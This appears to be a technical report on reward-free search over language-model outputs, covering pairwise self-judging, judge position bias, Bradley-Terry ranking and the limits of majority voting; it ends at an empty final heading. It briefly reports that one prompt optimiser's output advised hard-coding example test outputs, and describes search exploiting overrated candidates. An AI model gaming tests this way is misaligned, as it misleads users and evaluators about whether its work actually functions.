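# Reward-free optimisation of language-model outputs: what is lost and gained when search uses no reward model or correct answers

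## What reward-free search is and what it does without

In search over outputs, a language model writes several answers to the same question, and a procedure then chooses one of them or gives the better ones back to the model as material for another round. The search has a generator (the language model), a pool of candidates, a signal that ranks them, and a returned answer. A candidate is one complete output that the search may return, such as a worked solution, a program or a summary. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, class such methods as "test-time scaling" because they use extra computation at the moment of use to get better answers.

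Reward-free search generates candidate outputs and chooses among them without a trained reward model, external check or known correct answer. The signal used to rank candidates usually comes from outside the generator, but here it has to be self-generated. A self-generated signal is any indication of quality taken from the model itself, such as its preference between two of its own answers, the agreement among its samples, its critique of a draft, or the probability it assigns to its own output.

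The name "reward-free" is slightly misleading, because these signals are often turned into scores. *ETS* (2026), a method for steering a model's outputs without further training, samples several completions, gives 1 to each answer that matches the most common one and 0 to the others, and calls the result a "proxy reward". This report still counts that as reward-free, because the score comes entirely from the model's own samples.

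*SQUEEZE EVOLVE* (Maheswaran, Lakhani and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that covers most of the field. A search starts with a population of candidates, selects some of them using a "fitness" signal, recombines them into new candidates, and repeats. Majority voting is the shortest version, with a single round in which the most frequent final answer among many candidates is selected, even if it has less than half the votes. Self-refinement keeps a population of one, which the model repeatedly criticises and rewrites. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering programs, runs much the same loop with an external evaluator supplying the fitness signal. Reward-free search therefore differs from search with an external evaluator in where the fitness signal comes from, and much of the rest of the loop can stay the same.

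### The usual guides

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) explains the need for a reward model by treating text generation as a decision problem. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. All of these are known exactly, but the reward is missing. Unlike the rules of Go, which determine who won, the rules of text generation don't determine whether the finished text is good.

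A reward model is trained, usually on human judgements, to score outputs. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, and the model is trained to give the preferred answer a higher score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats the learned score as a surrogate for a true utility that nobody observes.

An external check tests an output without relying on the model's own evaluation of it. Examples include running a program on test inputs and verifying a formal proof with a proof checker. These checks are often nearly error-free, but only for the specific property they test. Benchmarks also come with known correct answers, called answer keys, which people with real questions mostly don't have.

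The simplest form of guided search is best-of-N selection. Given a prompt x, the model samples N candidates y₁ to y_N, and the search returns the one with the highest score r(x, yᵢ). The score is either learned by a reward model or set to 1 or 0 by an external check. Reward-free best-of-N follows the same procedure but replaces r with a signal the model generates itself.

### Coverage and selection accuracy

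Coverage, also written pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of N candidate answers is correct. If a model gets a certain kind of arithmetic problem right 40% of the time and makes four independent attempts at each problem, all four fail with probability 0.6⁴, or about 13%, so coverage is about 87%. In general, N independent attempts at a problem with success rate p include at least one correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

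Selection accuracy is the share of problems for which the search returns a correct candidate. Picking at random from the four candidates gives a selection accuracy of 40%, no better than a single try, while a selector that never errs gives 87%. A real search falls between those figures, depending on its ranking signal.

The 87% also depends on every problem being equally hard. Suppose the model solves half the problems 80% of the time and the other half never. It still scores 40% with one try per problem, but four tries now give a coverage of just under 50%, and more tries can't raise it above 50%.

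Real systems show the same gap. *GRACE* (2026), a system that answers questions about data tables, draws four candidates at a time and picks among them through a tournament of judge calls. Over 263 selection decisions, the pool held a correct candidate 77.6% of the time and the selector returned one 66.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for majority voting and 62.9% for a random pick. When a correct candidate was present, the selector found it in 86.3% of cases, but a random pick would have found it in about 81% (62.9 / 77.6). *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) uses a better measure, the fraction of the gap between voting accuracy and coverage (how often the pool holds a correct candidate) that a selector closes. For *GRACE*, that is (66.9 − 63.1) / (77.6 − 63.1), or about a quarter.

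The gap between coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, and the accuracy of the selected answers can become very large with large pools. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 solutions per mathematics problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the largest gain in accuracy from voting or a reward model was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The pool usually contained a correct answer, but these methods often failed to select it. The reward model's failure shows that an outside guide is not necessarily a good one. Where a proof checker or a test suite can identify correct answers, higher coverage translates directly into more solved problems.

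### Three places where outside information can enter

A search is "reward-free" if it uses no reward model or correct answers while it runs. The model's earlier training and the later scoring of the results may still use them.

In Duel-Evolve, for example, one model both writes the candidates and picks the winner of each pair. Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL-EVOLVE*, tested the method with Gemma 3 models on MathBench, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, and LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The search needed no reward model or answer key. But the Gemma 3 models had already been trained using reward models based on human feedback, feedback from executing code, and rewards for reaching the known correct answers to mathematics problems (Google DeepMind, *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). Their ability to compare two mathematics solutions without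 an answer key probably comes partly from that earlier training with known answers.

After the search ends, researchers need to know which answers were right to report accuracy. Karlekar and colleagues scored the returned multiple-choice letter against the answer key on MathBench, and the returned program against a hidden test suite on LiveCodeBench. The search did not use these scores, so it was still reward-free.

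When reward-free search succeeds, it therefore uses judgement that the model already has. Its success is not evidence that a model could have acquired that judgement without outside help.

### Hard cases

The Gemma judge is a hard case because human preferences shaped it. It fits the definition because it is a general-purpose model that the search uses for comparisons, and no outside score reaches the search while it runs. A model trained specifically to grade outputs does not fit, even if it gives its grades as ordinary text. Niu and colleagues describe one such model, GenRM, a verifier that gives its verdict through next-token prediction. Its output can look just like a chatbot's opinion, but it was trained for a different purpose. That difference is a matter of degree, so a slightly stricter or looser definition would also be reasonable.

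Written rubrics make it harder to say whether a search is reward-free. For programming problems, the judge in Duel-Evolve gets a ranked list of seven criteria, which starts with whether the program runs and ends with a warning against brute force. It also gets the hidden tests' time limit and a table of acceptable running times for each input size. People wrote this guidance with the benchmark in mind. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) searches for good prompts by having a model compare the outputs of two prompts. On open-ended questions, its judge gets the same criteria that the final evaluation uses. In both cases the rubric contains no answers and the model still has to decide which candidate meets the criteria, so such searches count as reward-free, although people have given the judge information about the final evaluation.

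A search guided by a judge whose rubric was derived from labels still uses a trained reward model. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) take records of software agents at work, each with its true outcome, and rewrite a judge's rubric until its verdicts match those outcomes as closely as possible. Then they freeze the text. They call the judge reward-free because it cannot consult the true outcome when it scores a new record. That is a legitimate but narrower use of the term, since the procedure is still training, although it stores what it learns in a prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

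Each LiveCodeBench problem comes with one to four example tests, and Duel-Evolve runs every candidate on them and adds the results to the judge's and generator's prompts. Karlekar and colleagues sort the methods they compare by the information each receives (the problem alone, the problem with solved examples, or correctness labels) and place their own among those that receive the problem alone. This is right for MathBench but hard to accept for the programming problems, because the example tests are part of the problem statement while the results of running a program on them are not. The prompt describes the tests as mainly a way to catch syntax and parsing errors, and passing them is weak evidence that a program will pass the hidden tests. They are still an external check, since whether a program crashes doesn't depend on the model's judgment. The programming result is therefore best read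 as search with a weak external check, and the mathematics result as search without one.

A prompt optimiser that uses labels to choose among candidate prompts is clearly not reward-free. *GEPA* (2025) was used this way in the Duel-Evolve comparison. It improves a prompt by having a model reflect on feedback about the prompt's failures, and in that comparison the feedback included whether each answer was correct. Wu and colleagues run their search on the model's comparisons alone, but in one variant they use labels at the end to pick the winning prompt. Even this limited use of labels can matter, since accuracy on a geometry task differed by 11.4 percentage points depending on whether the final prompt was chosen using labels or the model's own comparisons.

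### The argument in five premises

Papers on reward-free search seldom write out the argument for it in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. Search can reach a better candidate than the first answer.
2. The model's signal favours better candidates more often than not.
3. The signal's errors cancel with repetition.
4. The signal stays informative when the search selects outputs for it and reuses them.
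5. What the signal favours is what the user wants.

If all five hold, using more compute for the search gives the user a better answer, even though nothing outside the model defines "better".

Search can reach a better candidate only if the model can generate one, however good the judging is. For plain sampling, this means that coverage must exceed the accuracy of a single answer. For searches that rewrite and recombine, the model must be able to use its own drafts to build an answer it would seldom write from scratch.

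The signal must rank the better of two candidates first with a probability above one half. Even 51% is enough, but the probability has to hold for the pairs that the search actually compares. A judge that always prefers a sensible answer to gibberish may be no better than chance when both answers are sensible and one contains a small error.

Repeated judgements could turn a weak signal into a strong one if their errors cancel. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of being right each time it compares a pair, independently of its other verdicts. The majority of 25 verdicts on the same pair is then right about 85% of the time. If the judge is instead always right about 60% of pairs and always wrong about the other 40%, taking the majority leaves its accuracy at 60%. The premise is that real judges are more like the first judge than the second.

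A signal can also rank ordinary outputs well but misjudge the ones that a search finds. A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidates keeps both good ones and ones the signal overrates, and the longer it runs, the more overrated candidates it can find. With reward models, this problem is known as overoptimisation. Reusing candidates can make it worse. If the judge prefers a flawed candidate and the search gives it to the generator as an example to improve on, the flaw can reappear in the next batch, where the same judge has to catch what it missed before. Label-free training, which updates the model's weights using rewards computed from its own outputs, depends even more on the signal being reliable.

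Finally, "better" has to mean better for the person who asked. Even on multiple-choice mathematics questions, the Duel-Evolve judge is told to pick the candidate with the "most convincing reasoning", and a convincing solution can be wrong. A summary or a piece of advice may have no answer key to check it against afterwards. A model could then rank its own answers with perfect consistency by a standard the user does not share, and the search would return the answer that best meets that standard instead of the user's.

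## Pairwise self-judgement: the model picks the better of two answers

In pairwise self-judgement, a model picks the better of two candidate answers it has written. The method needs no rating scale, and it doesn't need short final answers that can be matched across samples, so it works on programs and explanations as well as on multiple-choice answers. Duel-Evolve, which Karlekar and colleagues released in February 2026, bases its entire search on these comparisons, using them to choose which candidates to keep, which ones to build on, and which one to return.

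### Why compare instead of score

A model could also grade each candidate separately, say from 1 to 10, and the search could return the one with the highest grade. But the grades have no fixed standard. Suppose each grade is the candidate's quality q plus a leniency c that changes from call to call. Candidate i then gets qᵢ + c, and candidate j, graded in another call, gets qⱼ + c′. The grades differ by (qᵢ − qⱼ) + (c − c′), and for two similar candidates the difference in leniency can easily be larger than the difference in quality. When both candidates are in the same prompt, the same leniency applies to both and cancels out.

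Real judges are less consistent than that, but two studies support the prediction. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models grade solutions from 1 to 10, either one at a time or in pairs. Grading in pairs improved the accuracy of the selected answers by up to 10%, and it was still more accurate when both methods used the same number of calls. Wu and colleagues found that comparing prompts picked better ones than scoring them separately in seven of eight combinations of model and task.

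Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, tested both methods on 500 pairs of solutions to olympiad programming problems. Direct comparison was right 86% of the time and separate grading 59%. Separate grading gave high grades to correct solutions but often to wrong ones too, which left many candidates tied at the top.

Comparison also loses information, because it ranks two answers without showing whether either is good. If all twenty candidates are wrong, the best of them still wins its comparisons, and nothing in the results indicates that the search should start again.

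### The order of the two answers

A judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first in the prompt. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates this effect from real preference by having the judge compare the same two answers in both orders. It scores each verdict +2 if the answer in the first slot is much better, +1 if it is slightly better, 0 for a tie, and −1 or −2 if the second is slightly or much better. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the judge's preference for an answer (q) but not of its preference for a slot (b), so the two verdicts are q + b and −q + b. If the judge calls the answer in the first slot slightly better both times, then q = 0 and b = 1, which means the verdicts came entirely from position.

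The effect of answer order can be very large in small models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of 1,120 answer pairs and found that the verdict failed to reverse in 76.2% of them for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B-Instruct and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Larger models tend to do better. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first slot's win rate strays from 50% in 21 judges, and found a range from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. But being larger or newer does not guarantee that a model's verdicts are consistent. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude-Haiku-4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts on a summarisation benchmark, choosing the second slot both times in 794 cases and the first slot both times in one.

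Wu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues randomise the order of the two candidates, which turns a fixed position bias into noise without extra calls. Duel-Evolve judges every pair in both orders and keeps the result only if the same candidate wins twice. Suppose a judge picks the better candidate 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. In random order, the judge is right 60% of the time. If the verdicts in the two orders are independent, it is right twice with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and wrong twice with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The search keeps 44% of the pairs, and about 73% of the kept verdicts are right. Each kept verdict takes about 4.5 calls on average.

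A statistical correction for display order would avoid discarding verdicts. *DIAL* (2026) includes display order as a variable in its ranking model, so the fit estimates the effect of position and the quality of the candidates together.

### How Duel-Evolve searches

Karlekar and colleagues treat the search as a dueling bandit problem. In an ordinary bandit problem, a gambler tries to find the best-paying of several slot machines without wasting too much money on the others. In the dueling version, the gambler plays two machines at a time and learns only which did better. Duel-Evolve compares candidates instead of machines, each comparison uses up judge calls instead of money, and new candidates keep being added during the search.

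The model first writes a pool of answers from the question alone. It then judges pairs of answers in both orders, giving a verdict of A, B or tie each time. The search records a win when both verdicts favour the same answer and discards every other result.

A Bradley–Terry model turns the recorded wins into a ranking. It gives each candidate i a number θᵢ, its utility, and sets

P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

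Equal utilities give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Unlike a count of wins, the model adjusts for the strength of each opponent. This matters when each candidate has been compared with only a few of the others, because a win count would overrate one that faced weak opponents.

Only differences between utilities affect the predictions, so adding 5 to all of them would change nothing. A Gaussian prior removes this freedom by assuming, before any duel, that each utility comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ₀². The fitted utilities are those that maximise

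Σ log σ(θ_winner − θ_loser) − Σ θᵢ² / (2σ₀²).

The left-hand sum runs over the recorded duels and is larger when the utilities predict the verdicts well. The right-hand sum pulls every utility towards 0, which prevents a candidate that has won its only duel from getting an infinite utility.

The search also needs an estimate of how uncertain each utility is. The Laplace approximation provides this by replacing the exact probability distribution with a bell curve centred on the fitted value. The width of the curve comes from the curvature of the objective at its peak. A sharp peak gives a narrow curve, because few other values are consistent with the verdicts. Karlekar and colleagues keep only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, so each candidate gets a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ.

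Thompson sampling then chooses the next pairs. The search draws one random utility for each candidate from its bell curve, ranks the candidates by these draws, and pairs those at the top. Strong candidates often rank there, but a weak-looking one with a wide curve occasionally does too, so it is compared again in case the early verdicts were wrong.

The search uses similar draws to choose parents, the candidates that the model gets as material for new ones. It also includes some recent candidates whose utility is still uncertain. On mathematics problems, the prompt contains six parents, each with its reasoning, answer and estimated utility, along with instructions to look for mistakes and never to copy an answer without checking it. On programming problems, it contains five parents, each with the judge's reasons for a recent win and a recent loss, results on the example tests, and a scratchpad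 of up to 500 characters that passes from parent to child.

To save calls, the search stops comparing a candidate with others once its upper confidence bound falls below the highest lower bound in the pool. The fit still uses that candidate's earlier results. When the budget runs out, the search returns the candidate with the highest μ.

### One round with three candidates

In an example with σ₀ = 1, the pool has three candidates, A, B and C. The judge picks A over B and B over C in both orders. It picks whichever of A and C comes first, so the search drops that pair.

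The two recorded wins give utilities of 0.40 for A, 0 for B and −0.40 for C. The standard deviations are about 0.90, 0.82 and 0.90, with B's the smallest because B was in both duels. The Bradley–Terry model now predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, although the search has no verdict on that pair. Such indirect inference reduces the number of comparisons the model needs. But here it leaves out the judge's failure to separate A from C, which is evidence that they are close. If the search counted the dropped pair as half a win for each side, as Zhou and colleagues do with ties, the prediction would fall to 64%.

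Suppose the random draws are 0.9 for A, −0.2 for B and 0.3 for C. The model compares A and C again because they have the highest draws, even though C has the lowest estimate. If the bounds are one standard deviation either side of each estimate, the search doesn't prune any answers yet, because C's upper bound of 0.50 is above the best lower bound, which is A's at −0.50.

If the judge gave each of its two clear verdicts ten times in total, the utilities would spread to 1.63, 0 and −1.63, and the search would prune both B and C. The formula treats each repeat as independent evidence, even if the judge is repeating the same mistake.

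The model then gets A, B and C with their scores and writes D. D starts with a utility of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it ranks above C before the judge has compared it with anything.

### What the experiments found

The MathBench test had 150 four-option problems, split evenly between middle-school, high-school and college level, and used the small open model Gemma-3-4b-it. Accuracy rose from 57% to 90% within ten generations and reached 94% by generation 64, where it stayed until the run ended at generation 150. Final accuracy was 98% on the middle-school problems and 92% on each of the harder sets.

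The strongest baseline was Feedback Descent, a search that keeps only one current best answer and repeatedly challenges it. Karlekar and colleagues report a lead over it of 20 percentage points in the abstract and 22 in the results, which puts Feedback Descent at 72% to 74%. They also ran best-of-N, which used the same judge and the same Bradley–Terry fit on N independent answers, without any rewriting. Best-of-N scored about the same as majority voting and well below Feedback Descent, so the judge alone was not enough to produce the gain on these problems.

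The question format limits what the 94% can show. With only four letters to choose from, even a dozen random guesses would include the right one 97% of the time. So the test mostly measures whether the search settles on the right letter, and is weak evidence of whether it can reach answers that the model would rarely write. Rewriting probably also helps the search settle on the right letter, because the model is prompted to audit several parents that may disagree, which makes each new candidate a further judgement on which letter is correct.

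LiveCodeBench is harder in this respect, because a program has to exist before a judge can pick it. Duel-Evolve solved 37.4% of 99 programming problems with a compressed version of the larger Gemma-3-27b-it. The paper reports a lead of more than 12 points over both Feedback Descent and GEPA, the prompt optimiser that gets correctness labels, while the conference abstract by Karlekar and colleagues gives 11. Either way, the lead is about a dozen problems. Best-of-N with the same judge also beat Feedback Descent and GEPA, so Duel-Evolve's lead over its strongest competitor is smaller than the headline figure.

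All the iterative methods received results from the example tests during the search, so these results can't easily explain Duel-Evolve's lead over Feedback Descent. They may explain part of its lead over plain sampling, but no experiment removes them from the search. GEPA was also a weak baseline in places. The researchers stopped it after 125 iterations because of its cost and extrapolated the rest of its curve. Its final programming prompt includes advice to hard-code the outputs of the example tests, which is useless on hidden tests.

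### Unequal budgets

Karlekar and colleagues compare the iterative methods generation by generation, and each generation of Duel-Evolve takes a lot of compute. On MathBench, each generation produces 12 new candidates, or 1,800 per problem over 150 generations, plus the initial pool. On LiveCodeBench, each produces 40, or 8,000 over 200 generations, although the search discards duplicates.

The judge calls are additional, and the paper doesn't report how many duels each generation runs. If every new MathBench candidate enters at least one duel, each generation has at least six duels and twelve judge calls, and the full run takes at least 3,600 calls per problem in total. The Feedback Descent baseline writes one candidate and makes one comparison per round, or about 300 calls in 150 rounds. On that assumption, Duel-Evolve used at least twelve times as many calls.

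The early part of the curve allows a fairer comparison. After ten generations, Duel-Evolve had written 120 new candidates and scored 90%. Feedback Descent had written 150 by the end of its run and scored 72% to 74%. So the number of candidates probably doesn't explain Duel-Evolve's lead on MathBench, though the number of judge calls still might. The paper doesn't give N for majority voting or best-of-N, so it is unclear how either would do with 1,800 samples.

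Zhou and colleagues counted the model calls OpenDeepThink makes. Like Duel-Evolve, it uses one model as generator and judge and a Bradley–Terry ranking, but it makes only about 285 calls per problem: 20 for the initial solutions, 165 for three generations of comparing and rewriting, and 100 for a final round of comparisons. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and no example tests to run, it raised accuracy on 192 programming problems from 61% for a single attempt to 83%, which equals the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the initial 20. On the 64 hardest problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 50%.

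The best control used 300 calls for six rounds of self-refinement, followed by eight separate grades per candidate. It reached 41% on the hard problems, nine points below OpenDeepThink. In its pool, 33% of candidates were correct, against 36% for OpenDeepThink, so most of the gap comes from comparing candidates instead of grading them separately.

Another of their controls shows less than they suggest. They graded each of the initial 20 solutions 14 separate times, and selecting by those grades found a correct solution on 26% of the hard problems. They contrast this with the 50% their method reached, but that was after rewriting the solutions. On the same solutions before rewriting, pairwise comparisons reached 23%, so they were no more accurate than grading, though they took only 40 calls instead of 280.

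### Other ways to use the comparisons

*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) introduced a method built around written critiques. After each comparison, the judge explains why the winner is better and what to improve, and the model gets all the explanations so far when it writes the next challenger. The model therefore has suggestions for what to change next, whereas from a preference alone it could learn only whether a change helped or hurt.

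The weakness is that only one candidate survives. If the judge were right in 86% of duels, a correct answer would beat ten wrong challengers in a row with probability 0.86¹⁰, or about 22%. Duel-Evolve keeps the losers and their records, so a good candidate that loses a duel can still recover in later ones.

Of the three tasks that Lee and colleagues tried, only one used a model as the judge. Models wrote drawings as code, and GPT-5-mini compared them in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. After five rounds, the refined drawings won every comparison with directly prompted ones in most combinations of subject and style. Because a model also judged these comparisons, the wins show that the search produces drawings that the model judge prefers. The paper's better-known results relied on docking scores for drug-like molecules and labelled examples for prompts.

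Prompt Duel Optimizer looks for one prompt that works across a whole dataset. Wu and colleagues estimate the chance that prompt i beats prompt j only from duels between the two, rather than placing all prompts on a single scale. After i has W wins and L losses against j, the estimate is a Beta(W + 1, L + 1) distribution. They look for the Copeland winner, the prompt that beats the largest number of others more than half the time. This works even when preferences are circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), which Bradley–Terry can't represent. However, a duel gives no information about other pairs. In the example above, the estimate for A against C would stay at 50%. A pool of 50 prompts has 1,225 pairs to learn about.

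Choosing duels by Thompson sampling instead of at random can save many rounds. On three of four question-answering tasks, it found prompts in five rounds that were about as good as those random pairing found in fifteen. But it can't make up for a poor judge. When two prompts led to different answers, the Llama-3.3-70B judge picked the right one 89% of the time on an object-tracking task and 59% of the time on a geometry task. In a test with 20 prompts, the search reached the second-best prompt on the tracking task but stayed around sixth to eighth place on geometry. With a perfect judge, it would have reached the best prompt by round four.

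Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, use a knockout tournament to choose among eight candidates. In each match, five separately prompted judges compare the two answers, each on one aspect, such as logical soundness. Each judge sees the answers in both orders, and a coin toss settles any disagreement between its two verdicts. The seven matches take 70 judge calls, with no rewriting. The judges' preferences formed a consistent ranking in 89% to 98% of candidate triples, against 75% for coin flips, so a single scale like Bradley–Terry's is a reasonable approximation.

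Most of the experiments used a smaller model to judge a larger model's answers. When the same model wrote and judged the answers, the tournament beat majority voting by 1 to 11 points on all four tests scored by accuracy, though majority voting uses no judge calls.

Guan and Du also replaced the five aspect judges with a plain question about which solution is better. This is closer to what Duel-Evolve asks on mathematics problems. Asking the plain question five times per match instead of once added less than 3.5 points on every accuracy test. Using five different aspects instead added between 2 and 13 points more, which suggests that the plain judge was often repeating its errors. When the smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash judged Gemini-3.1-Pro's answers, the tournament with five plain verdicts per match scored below majority voting on all four accuracy tests.

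## Agreement among samples and the limits of majority voting

Majority voting needs no judge, and it scored higher than some of those tournaments. It returns the most frequent final answer, so its only signal is agreement among the samples. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) describes how votes can also supply the rewards in label-free training.

Majority voting requires final answers that can be matched across samples, so Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) don't use it for code in *Extending Test-Time Scaling*. When the reasoning matters as well as the result, they vote on the final answer and then have the model choose the best solution among those that reached it. Semantic voting avoids the need for exact matches by grouping free-text answers by meaning.

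### When the most common answer is right

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, states that voting assumes correct reasoning is more stable across samples than incorrect reasoning. Valid derivations of a sum all lead to the same number, while arithmetic slips tend to lead to different ones. The assumption fails when the mistakes have a common cause, such as when most samples misread the question in the same way.

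As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that a single sample gives that answer, so majority voting settles on the most probable answer. In the long run, voting is right if the correct answer is more probable than every wrong answer, and wrong if any wrong answer is more probable than the correct one.

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 30% and ten wrong answers have 7% each. A single sample is wrong 70% of the time, but the right answer is more than four times as likely as any wrong answer. With ties broken at random, a vote over 10 samples is right about 63% of the time, and a vote over 50 samples about 98%.

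Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and many rare answers the rest of the time. Ten samples contain at least one right answer with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, but majority voting returns it only about 35% of the time. That is slightly better than a single sample, because the rare answers hardly ever win a vote. As the number of samples grows, the common wrong answer becomes more likely to win, so the right answer is returned about 11% of the time with 100 samples and less than one time in 10,000 with 1,000 samples.

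The speed at which a vote settles depends on the margin γ, the difference in probability between the most common answer and the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that with N samples and K possible answers, the vote returns the most common one with probability at least

1 − (K − 1)e^(−Nγ²/2).

This guarantee is conservative. In the example with ten wrong answers, γ is 0.23 and the formula guarantees 95% only at about 200 samples. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives the same bound for the case where the right answer leads, but also gives one half as the critical success rate for voting. That threshold applies only when there are two possible answers. With more, the right answer can win with a success rate of 30%, as above.

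### Coverage rises while selection stalls

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured how often real votes meet this condition. They used a published set of 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems, all from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small open model. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. Coverage rose to 88%, while the accuracy of majority voting reached 45% at about 64 samples and then hardly changed. The vote returned a wrong answer for roughly half the problems where the pool contained a right one.

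Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling, because it equals the share of problems whose most common answer (the mode) is right. Voting was still useful on these problems. Only 20% of them had a right answer in more than half their samples, so over half of the vote's successes came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but where its mistakes were scattered across different answers. The ceiling was higher for a larger model on easier problems. With 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics, coverage was 100% but voting solved only 87% of the problems.

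One suggested guide to when to stop sampling is the effective number of answers, 1/Σp(a)², which had a median of about 13 on the competition problems. It is a poor guide when the leading answers are almost equally common. If two answers have probabilities of 51% and 49%, the effective number is about 2, but it takes nearly 7,000 samples for a majority vote to return the more common answer 95% of the time.

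Their correlation ceiling is a separate limit, on how precisely repeated sampling can estimate a model's average accuracy on a benchmark. If researchers make n attempts at each problem, those attempts are worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same problem. It is high when problems differ greatly in difficulty, because one attempt then reveals a lot about how the next will go. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ. In the earlier example of a model that solves half the problems 80% of the time and the other half never, ρ is two-thirds. Even a thousand attempts per problem then carry no more information about average accuracy than 1.5 independent attempts would. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the grade-school problems, ρ was 0.47, so the 10,000 attempts were worth about two. The remedy is to test more problems.

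The correlation ceiling does not explain why voting stalls, because the ceiling comes from differences between problems and each vote concerns only one problem. Across five separate runs of the small model, the correlation that remained within a problem was only about 0.0007, so its samples were almost independent. A majority vote over independent samples still converges on a wrong answer if that answer is the most probable.

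### When voting lowers accuracy

Majority voting can raise average accuracy even when it lowers the chance of a right answer on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of 198 graduate-level science questions from two small models. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

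The two results are compatible because the gains can be much larger than the losses. If the right answer appears in 10% of samples and loses the vote, expected accuracy on that question falls by 10 points, whereas if it appears in 40% and wins, accuracy rises by 60. The share of harmed questions therefore makes voting look more harmful than it is. Voting mostly does harm when a wrong answer is more common than the right one, and a single sample would usually have been wrong on those questions too.

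The level of agreement helped only slightly in identifying which votes to trust. On the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's vote was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%, while guessing among the four options would give 25%. Bahuguna also tried accepting the leading answer early if at least six of eight samples agreed, and otherwise voting with all 64. This used about a third fewer samples but did not raise accuracy.

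*Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) reports a much larger fall in accuracy when models voted on whether worked solutions to linear equations were correct. Some solutions contained valid but unusual steps, such as doubling both sides before solving. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, rejected the reasoning in about three quarters of the correct solutions with such steps. Over the whole unusual set, which also included flawed solutions, taking the majority of seven samples lowered the model's accuracy from 54% to 31% at judging the reasoning and from 76% to 32% at judging the final answer.

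Mazdarani and Toxtli propose that voting reinforces a wrong rule if the model applies it consistently. This could account for the fall on reasoning, but not for all of the fall on final answers. A wrong verdict needs at least four wrong votes out of seven. If 23.7% of the individual votes had been wrong, as the single answers were, at most 23.7% × 7/4, or about 41%, of the verdicts could have been wrong, but 68% were. The randomly sampled votes must therefore have been less accurate than the single answers, which came from deterministic decoding.

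Voting did better in some of their other tests. After fine-tuning on labelled examples, Qwen3-14B correctly located the first error in 82% of the unusual solutions with voting and 45% without, although the two conditions also differed in sampling.

### Errors that different models share

A vote among different models might avoid one model's habitual mistakes. It fits the definition of reward-free search only loosely, because it uses answers from outside the generator, although none of the models is a trained scorer. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested such a vote with 15 models and 305 four-option questions. The vote scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average,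 although this figure is inflated if it includes questions that only one model missed.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answer and that voting does not help. At least one of the 15 models chose the right option on 98.4% of questions, but this is weak evidence of collective knowledge, because at least one of 15 random guessers would do so on 98.7%. Voting did help compared with using a typical model. The models averaged about 0.75, and the vote beat 11 of them. It lost to the four strongest, but Manrique and colleagues needed an answer key to identify them. A user without one may not know which model to trust on Colombian law.

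Shared errors reduce the value of each extra model, and here the formula for n_eff does apply to the voters. Bay and Yearick cite Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, for an average error correlation of about 0.39 among nine judge models. Nine such judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Extra models add more when they fail on different questions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement among independently trained models can beat process reward models, which score a solution step by step. In its theory, the decisive factor is the difference between the voting models' errors.

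### Overturning the majority

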